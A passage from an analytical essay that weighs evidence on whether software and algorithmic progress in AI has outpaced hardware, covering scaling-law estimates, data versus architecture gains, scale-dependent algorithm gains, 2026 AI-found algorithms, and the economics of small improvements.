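ln L = ln B − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β measures how much more data helps, g measures how much a year of better software helps, and Y − Y₀ is the number of years since the starting date. The rate of software progress is g/β. The last term, ε, is how far a laboratory's software is ahead of the average for its time. Outsiders cannot observe ε, so the fit has to leave it out, which does not bias the estimates as long as ε is unrelated to D. But laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

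The bias can be in either direction. If the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, the fit attributes some of software's effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and software progress looks slower than it was. If a laboratory with better methods uses less data because it can stay ahead without more, the estimate of β is too low and software progress looks faster. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, but the fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

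Whitfill also compared two estimates of β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the software fixed and about 0.04 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Taken at face value, the gap means that the paper overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Compute requirements would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and software would be improving more slowly than chips. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The paper attributes the gap to the size of the networks in its data. Ho, a joint first author of the paper, conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

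*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Over the study period, software shared across the field became only 7.5 times more efficient, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The paper concludes that compute drives progress among the most capable models, and that better software does more for small, cheap models that are catching up.

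Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of Whitfill's problem. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. They could then compare an old model with a new one even if the two had never taken the same test. On this scale, a model's ability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within a family, such as the different sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. Models in a family are trained in the same way, so differences in software can't distort the slope. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Each year's software improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

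But Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of four models each, and the slopes differ. LLaMA 2 gives a 4-fold gain per year and LLaMA 3.1 a 20-fold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50. A small error in k changes the estimated gain a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. They also had to assume that software helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

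Together, these estimates make it likely that software for neural networks has improved faster than chips, but they are too uncertain to show whether it has also outpaced the growth in total training compute.

### What falling prices measure

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than software has improved by any of the usual estimates. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

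This is the cost of using a model, not of training it, and it reflects cheaper hardware, better software and the seller's profit. The timing of the fall suggests that profit matters. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of achieving a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too. One reader commented that investors are also covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall.

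Looking only at models that anyone can download helps to remove the effect of profit, because many companies can sell access to the same model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes figures for such models in which hardware lowered prices about 1.3-fold a year and software 3-fold, or about 4-fold together. The gap between 4 and 13 may be due to pricing, but the tests and the years also differ. The choice of test alone can matter a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

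Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure from 21,024 posted prices. For models of equal quality, the price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more text to answer a question, which cancelled out the lower price of each word. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could do the job, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Neither figure measures software progress well, and the 13-fold decline in particular shouldn't be compared with chip prices as if software had caused all of it.

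### Better data or better algorithms

Software, as defined here, includes training data, which may account for most of the gain. Ho doubted the usual explanation, a steady stream of better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Training text has changed much more, from lightly selected pages to heavily filtered and partly machine-written material, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on it.

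In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that separates the two contributions. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one published model recipe (a network's design and training method) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and was filtered by a trained program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

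They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs each. To see how performance rises with compute, they also used five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs, trying several network sizes at each to find the best balance between network size and amount of text. They compared the networks on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because error in predicting words depends on the text used for the comparison. From the scores they worked out the compute-equivalent gain of each new recipe or collection over the 2019 version.

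At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data brought a 12.0-fold gain (1.51 times a year), and six years of better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain (1.24 times a year). The two hardly depended on each other, since adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But changing both at once brought a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years (1.57 times a year), compared with the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

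At this scale, software improved only slightly faster than chips (1.57, compared with the recent 1.49 for chip performance per dollar), and recipes alone improved more slowly than chips. This is the least favourable direct measurement for Yudkowsky's claim in neural networks. It comes from an experiment, so it avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described.

The result is less precise than its decimal places imply, partly because the 7-by-7 grid used only one training run for each combination. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile contains a lot of medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, which help little on tests in everyday English. A different set of tests, such as programming tests, could have reversed that order. The researchers also had limited resources to tune each recipe, and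 they think the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a separate rough calculation for nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post's estimates are a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from fitting the program to its chips. These are guesses chosen to fit the known total, but here too data contributes more than algorithms. The three software factors, including data, multiply to 100, far more than the factor for hardware.

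Some gains that seem to come from better data depend on compute that someone else used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho mentions, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, but the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. An estimate that includes distilled models can therefore attribute to software a gain that someone else's hardware made possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for a similar reason.

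Engineering work can cause a different error, which is counting the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may call that a 1.5-fold software gain. But an estimate of hardware growth that assumes the new chips run at 60% already includes that gain.

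The two researchers who ran the September 2026 experiment gave several reasons why the split between data and recipes could be different for large models. Their biggest runs used about a millionth of the compute of a 2024 frontier model. They think better recipes have helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on network design aims to prevent this. A small network without these problems gains nothing from the solutions. Newer designs also handle long texts better and run more efficiently once trained, but the experiment used only short texts and did not measure the efficiency of running a finished model.

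Better data, on the other hand, may help small models more than large ones. A small network can learn only a limited amount, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large one has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filtering also leaves less text. A developer with a huge amount of computing power would have to repeat that text dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Because of both effects, data would account for less of the progress and recipes for more as models grow. But the experiment left out post-training and text written by paid experts or by other models, and frontier developers spend heavily on data in these areas.

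## Why an algorithm's gain depends on the size of the machine

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better designs and training methods help large networks more than small ones. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for the years up to 2023. In small networks, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They could account for most of the rest only after dropping the assumption that an improvement helps every network by the same factor.

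### Taking improvements out one at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a working system to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced single components with older ones, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
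|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters during training, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for how units respond to their inputs | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

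These gains don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, leaving only the AdamW method in place, the network became only 1.33 times less efficient, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted a 3.55-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine. A study that measures improvements one at a time and multiplies the results will therefore tend to overstate progress.

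Moving from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to a modern Transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Published estimates for improvements the study couldn't test add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together, these factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

### LSTMs against Transformers

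The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual design for processing language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer compares each token directly with the tokens before it, which takes more computation but lets it process a whole passage at once.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They tuned the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made in training, separately for each design. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. L is the error in predicting the next token, and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no network could avoid:

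Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The LSTM has the smaller constant, which gives it the advantage when C is small. The Transformer has the steeper slope, so its error falls faster as compute grows. To get the compute-equivalent gain, give the LSTM compute C and ask how much compute, C′, the Transformer needs for the same error:

86.2 × C′^−0.093 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

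C′ = (86.2 / 39.7)^(1/0.093) × C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 4,200 × C^0.72

f(C) = C / C′ ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

The exponent 0.28 is 1 minus the ratio of the two slopes. If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same on machines of every size. On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, an improvement that raised the slope k instead of the level b would also produce a gain that depends on the size of the machine.

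| LSTM's compute (FLOPs) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 |
| 10^15 | 4 |
| 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^20 | about 90 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | about 365 |

Below about 10^13 FLOPs of training compute, the formula gives a gain of less than 1, so the Transformer is no improvement. A computer that performs a million FLOPs per second would need about 116 days to do that much, so even after three months of training the Transformer would show no gain. One of the graphics chips that Gundlach and colleagues used can do the same amount of arithmetic in about a second.

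This crossing is an illustration and not a measurement, because the fits start at 10^16 FLOPs, a thousand times higher. At the experiment's ratio of 40 tokens of text per parameter, 10^13 FLOPs would train a network of about 200,000 parameters. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so such a network could store about four numbers for each and would have nothing left to process them with. Both designs would have an error of about 7.2, compared with 10.8 for blind guessing. The straight lines might well bend before they meet. The measured part of the result is that the gain grew from 7.9 to 29 between an easier and a harder error target within the tested range. (The rounded constants above give slightly lower values, 7 and 25.)

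Later improvements to the Transformer, by contrast, seem to help small and large networks by about the same modest factor. A version with older components had a slope of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent hardly changed the slope either.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough outside check on the formula, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs to train, and a basic Transformer did slightly better with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of at least 23-fold. The formula gives about 87-fold at that budget. The 2017 paper compared the Transformer with the strongest translation systems of the day, not plain LSTMs, so we would expect a smaller gain.

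### Dividing a budget between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the network larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that network size and the amount of text should grow about equally. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on small networks.

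Gundlach and colleagues took DeepMind's fitted law as correct and worked out what a developer loses by following the older rule. Under that rule, with N for parameters and D for tokens,

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27.

At 10^19 FLOPs this gives a network of about 270 million parameters, and the Chinchilla rule gives 230 million, which is practically the same advice. At 10^23 FLOPs the old rule gives 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the new one gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. To find the gain, one puts the old rule's choice into DeepMind's law and asks how little compute would have reached the same error with the better choice:

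M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

M is about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOPs, 1.8 at 10^21, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The two rules agree at about 10^19, so the better one gives no gain there, and researchers working near that scale could not have noticed the mistake from their results. Below that scale M rises again, and the formula gives 2.6 at 10^16, so a gain can shrink and then grow as machines get larger.

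This part of the argument is a calculation, and nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule. If only a few did, correcting that error can't explain much of the progress since.

### The 88% and how far to trust it

For the compute of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The change from LSTMs to Transformers trained by the Kaplan rule accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else they counted for 2.6. (The rounded factors multiply to slightly more than the total.) In logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up

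(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = 88%.

The 352 and the 365 in the table above are close only by coincidence. The table shows how little compute a Transformer needs to match an LSTM with a fixed amount. The published totals seem to show instead how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer with a fixed amount. Calculated that way, the same two fits give about 3,600 for a modern Transformer with ideal amounts of data. The two methods give different results whenever the slopes differ, so any stated gain needs to specify which model's compute is fixed.

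Commentators often quote larger totals from the first version of the paper. For example, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research group Forethought, gives a gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs. The current version of the paper stops at 2023, and its total still falls short of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, which the experiments did not test, could account for some of that gap.

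For small machines, at 10^16 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues put all the software progress they can account for at about 20-fold, against 32-fold from ten years of better chips. A developer with a small budget therefore gained less from better algorithms than from better chips, while one at the frontier gained about a hundred times more from algorithms. Yudkowsky's generalisation holds for only one of these developers, even though both had the same algorithms to choose from.

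The total is fragile because the estimate for 2023 extends the lines nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformers in the experiment, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. When the lines still had to pass through the measured error at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When the constants were kept fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is needlessly harsh because it also changes the errors in the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much safer than the specific figure of 88%.

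The LSTM's slope is the most likely weak point. The field took years to find the best way to scale Transformers, and few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for the large LSTMs could narrow the gap. But the researchers found that two LSTM layers were no better than one, and they tuned the learning rate at eleven sizes, so an easy fix is unlikely.

A growth rate for software is also meaningless without a stated baseline algorithm, and better measurements wouldn't change that. Suppose a developer invents nothing and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. The efficiency of its models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases, but against an ordinary Transformer the gain stays twofold and progress is zero. The older the baseline, the more of the growth may come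 from hardware.

This evidence does not prove that algorithms must favour large machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which software level A multiplies compute T only while T is larger than A, so with T fixed, capability stops at T² however good the software gets. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for methods that would use it. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found methods that make better use of small training runs. The fitted lines are consistent with both explanations, since the experiments cover only algorithms that people chose to develop.

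### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual components. They trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style network, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added one change at a time. The changes included sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which shares part of the network's stored information to save memory.

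| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Both attention methods made the smaller network worse and barely changed the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on compute and that the others don't. Their figures support the first claim but not the second, because the combined gain of the other methods fell by nearly half when the network doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. In the larger network, sparse attention also finished with a lower error than the unchanged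 network (3.418 against 3.542), which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1. Multi-query attention is useful mainly after training, where it made one part of a translation system 12 times faster, so a test of training compute was bound to undervalue it.

The evidence for mixture-of-experts networks is better. These networks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token, so they can have many more parameters without much more arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues counted the gain as a constant factor of 2. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 networks at Ant Group and found that the gain over an ordinary, or dense, network grew steadily with compute. They used runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to predict a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

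They then tested the prediction with a network of 17.5 billion parameters that used only 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense network of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with a little over seven times less arithmetic. This is only one pair of models, and Forethought cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOPs, so the size of the effect is unsettled. If the factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' total grows with scale, the scale-dependent share rises from 88% to about 97%.

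The saving in arithmetic also requires more memory. All 17.5 billion parameters have to be in memory even though most of them are unused at any moment, and they take up nearly three times as much room as the dense network's. A program that needs less arithmetic may therefore still not fit in a small machine's memory, as with Stockfish's network on a 486.

Filtering training text, by contrast, seems to help small networks but not large ones given enough training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares networks trained on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, with networks trained on what remained after one of five filters. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest network, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on nearly every filtered version, however long it trained.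 Networks with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version.

This fits the suggestion from the September 2026 experiment that small networks lack the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Large networks benefited even from extra pages whose words were in random order, since shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar reversal for captioned pictures, where a filter kept only about 10% of the collection and long training runs had to repeat that 10% dozens of times.

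Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text starts to outperform training on text selected by a common filter near 10^30 FLOPs. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, some 2,000 times less, so filtering still helps everyone today. The projection extrapolates a long way, from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection of 240 trillion. Still, filters are a counterexample to the idea that weak machines always gain less from better software, because the owner of a small computer gains a lot from well-chosen text, though little from a Transformer.

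### Growth rates and constant factors

Computer scientists knew this pattern long before neural networks. They describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, and usually ignore constant multipliers. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 100 × n × log₂ n. With a million items, the new method is about 500 times faster. With fewer than about 1,000, it is slower, because the factor of 100 outweighs the better growth rate. The lines for the LSTM and the Transformer cross for the same reason.

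Multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), which is most of what a neural network does, is the classic example. The ordinary method splits each matrix into four blocks and needs 8 multiplications of blocks and 4 additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications and 18 additions. If a block has m rows, the ordinary method takes 2m³ − m² operations to multiply two of them, so the totals are:

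Ordinary method: 8(2m³ − m²) + 4m² = 16m³ − 4m²

One round of Strassen's method: 7(2m³ − m²) + 18m² = 14m³ + 11m²

Strassen's total is smaller once m is above 7.5, or for matrices with at least 16 rows. On real computers, the crossover is usually at hundreds or thousands of rows, because the extra additions move a lot of data through memory and chips are built to run the ordinary method very fast. Each round saves at most an eighth of the work, so large savings need many rounds and very large matrices.

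Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, who also worked on the LSTM experiment, found the same effect in a survey of 113 families of algorithms, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). About 30% of the families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items, and about 43% had for problems with a billion. The true shares may be lower, because the survey relied mainly on growth rates, which leave out constant factors. But the same algorithms can improve faster or slower than hardware depending on the size of the problem, and someone with a weak computer is limited to small problems.

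### The algorithms that AI found in 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems found methods for several of the oldest problems in computing whose running time grows more slowly with problem size. Most of these methods are faster only on problems larger than any computer could hold, although judged by growth rate alone they would be among the largest software gains ever made. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls most of the results "galactic", the term for methods with this limitation, though he allows that some are not.

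For matrix multiplication, the number of operations grows as a power of the number of rows, n. The power was 3 for the ordinary method, 2.81 for Strassen's and about 2.371 for the best method known in 2024. OpenAI's system lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof also shows that every method needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions at any size. For n = 1,000 that is 2.8 million, against a billion for the ordinary method, so no program could cut the multiplications more than about 360-fold. Maier expects no change to practical computing from the result, which concerns how the count grows and not how fast programs run.

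The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n steps for n samples. An AI-found method from October reduced the step count by only a tiny power of the logarithm, and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described it as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". The November result is much stronger, taking about n√(log n) steps. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the step count falls by at most a factor of four or five, ignoring constant factors, according to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*.

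The constants decide whether anything is left of that. The paper behind the result doesn't give them, but one can ask how small they would have to be. If the new method's constant is c times the old one's, it wins when

c × n × √(log₂ n) < n × log₂ n, or n > 2^(c²).

With c = 5, the new method takes fewer steps than the old one from about 34 million samples, which is a realistic size, but with c = 10 it needs more than 10^30 samples, far more than all the world's computers could store. A constant of 10 would be modest for a method of this kind, and moving data through memory, which the step count ignores, could easily raise it further.

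The new method for integer multiplication takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for numbers of n bits, and in the first version ε was 2^−182. For a number with 10^24 bits, it saves less than one part in 10^54 of the steps that the previous n log n method takes, even if the two have equal constant factors. David Harvey, who helped find the previous record method, still considers this an enormous advance. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he points out that most experts thought no saving of this kind was possible, and that earlier improvements to the growth rate were far smaller. According to Buterin's account, the method replaces part of the Fourier transform with simpler transforms, which it can do slightly faster only if each one is large and a vast number of them run together.

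The result on 3-SAT is harder to judge. 3-SAT is the form of the SAT problem in which each condition involves three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time to solve its worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. An AI system disproved this in October, but a solving time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be very long. For example, a hypothetical method that takes 2^(100n / log₂ n) steps beats one that takes 2^n only when log₂ n is above 100, which again means more than 10^30 variables. Buterin lists the disproof among the year's discoveries but doesn't give a problem size at which it would save time. The disproof also concerns the worst cases, while the solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested exploit patterns in the problems engineers have, so a better worst case need not make any of those problems easier.

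## When a small improvement does not pay for itself

Nobody has a practical reason to use an algorithm that saves no time on problems of realistic size. Yudkowsky's remark about weak computers covers a less obvious case, in which an improvement helps, but too little to justify the effort. The 2013 report explains the idea in two footnotes, one about a company and one about spider-sized brains.

### The investor

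The company can buy an innovation that costs $1,000,000 and improves all its processes by 1%. Yudkowsky calls this a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. The small company gets back $100,000 and the large one $10 million. In general, an innovation that costs C and improves everything by a fraction g pays for itself if the company is worth more than

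C / g = $1,000,000 / 0.01 = $100,000,000.

Someone who spends $10,000 a year on computers saves $100 a year from a program that is 1% more efficient, enough to pay for an hour or two of a programmer's time. A developer with a $1 billion computing bill saves $10 million and can hire a team.

Copying software costs almost nothing, though, so whether an improvement pays for itself depends on all the hardware that will run it. Ten companies worth $10 million each could share the cost of the innovation and break even together. Similarly, an improvement for a weak computer is more likely to pay for itself if a million other people own one like it.

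The footnote also assumes that a 1% improvement is worth 1% to everybody. On a weak computer the benefit can shrink much faster than the hardware bill, because many tasks give no reward for partial progress. A simple model illustrates this (it is not fitted to any data):

p = E / (E + E₀)

Here p is the chance that a program completes some task, and E is effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by software quality. E₀ is the effective compute at which the program succeeds half the time. The table shows what happens when a programmer doubles the quality of the software, which also doubles E.

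| E before the doubling | Success before | Success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ / 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| E₀ / 100 | 0.99% | 1.96% | 0.97 |
| E₀ / 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| E₀ | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10 E₀ | 90.9% | 95.2% | 4.3 |
| 100 E₀ | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Suppose that each doubling costs as much as one percentage point of success is worth. Writing x for E / E₀, a doubling adds

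2x / (1 + 2x) − x / (1 + x) = x / ((1 + x)(1 + 2x)).

This equals 0.01 when x is 0.0103 or 48.5, so a doubling produces a net gain only when x is between them. The lower value, just above E₀/100, is the break-even point for a weak computer.

A programmer who makes only changes that pay for themselves will stop at E₀/100, where the next doubling loses 0.03 of a point. A programmer who plans ahead will continue, because the next seven doublings together raise the success rate from 1% to 56% and cost only seven points. The seventh alone adds 17 points. From E₀/10,000, each of the first seven doublings loses money, and the project comes out ahead only after eleven.

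The planner also has to know roughly where E₀ is. When a method succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it is hard to tell whether it needs a hundred times more computing power or will never work. This seems to me a bigger obstacle in practice than the cost, since investors often accept early losses when they can see what they are waiting for.

Better hardware helps both programmers. In the model, doubling a machine's speed raises E exactly as much as doubling software quality, and the programmer doesn't have to do anything. If machines double in speed every two years, someone who starts at E₀/10,000 reaches the break-even point in a little over 13 years. From then on, each software improvement pays for itself, and a historian of the field might well credit software with most of the progress.

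### When hardware is abundant

Above 48.5 E₀ the program already succeeds 98% of the time, so another doubling would add too little to be worthwhile. Returns can also vanish because something else has become the limit. Yudkowsky gives the example of meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and each later one takes one more than the last, so nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55.

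In practice, people with plenty of hardware move on to harder tasks. This raises E₀ and puts them back in the middle of the table, where improvements are worth making.

The owner of a weak computer can likewise choose easier tasks, which seriously weakens the argument about weak computers. In the model, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal E / E₀, so doubling E doubles the odds and adds 120 Elo points on fast and slow machines alike. A chess programmer whose program almost never beats a grandmaster learns little from those games. But if the new version plays the old one on the same slow machine, the doubling raises its score from 50% to 67%, which is easy to notice. In hippke's experiments, slow machines gained more Elo points from extra speed than fast ones did. A weak computer therefore blocks step-by-step improvement mainly when the task is hard, can't be replaced with an easier one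 and gives no credit for getting closer.

### Reinforcement learning

The closest thing to a measured break-even curve comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer fails or every answer succeeds, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

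If a model attempts each question eight times and succeeds half the time, 99% of questions produce a useful mixture of successes and failures. That share falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.08% at a success rate of 0.01%, so the developer wastes nearly all the computation.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, puts the useful range at success rates of roughly 20–80%, which is E₀/4 to 4E₀ in the model above. R2E-Gym-Lite, a collection of 4,578 programming problems, was hard enough to be useful but still feasible for a language model with 14 billion parameters. On the hardest collections, nearly every attempt failed and training stalled at once, while the language model had already mastered the easiest ones. The 20% and 80% limits are a rule of thumb, but the method itself makes training break down when nearly all attempts fail or nearly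 all succeed.

A model can be below the break-even point for one skill and above it for another. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to produce diagrams of business processes. Without a preparatory round of learning from examples, the model's score for correct syntax stalled at 0.664, which was 0.262 below its score with preparation. The paper attributes this to early answers that were all so poor that ranking them gave only noise. The score for how well people can understand the diagrams reached 0.885 without preparation, only 0.049 lower than with it.

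In tests by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small model gained much more from imitating a larger one than from its own trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the larger model, a reasoning model called R1 with 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on 800,000 samples from R1.

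Other teams soon did better with smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi trained by reinforcement learning from its own base model. It reached 56.4%, beating DeepSeek's result for a model more than four times larger. Another 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.8%, but it started from a network that had already learned from R1, so part of its ability depended on DeepSeek's hardware.

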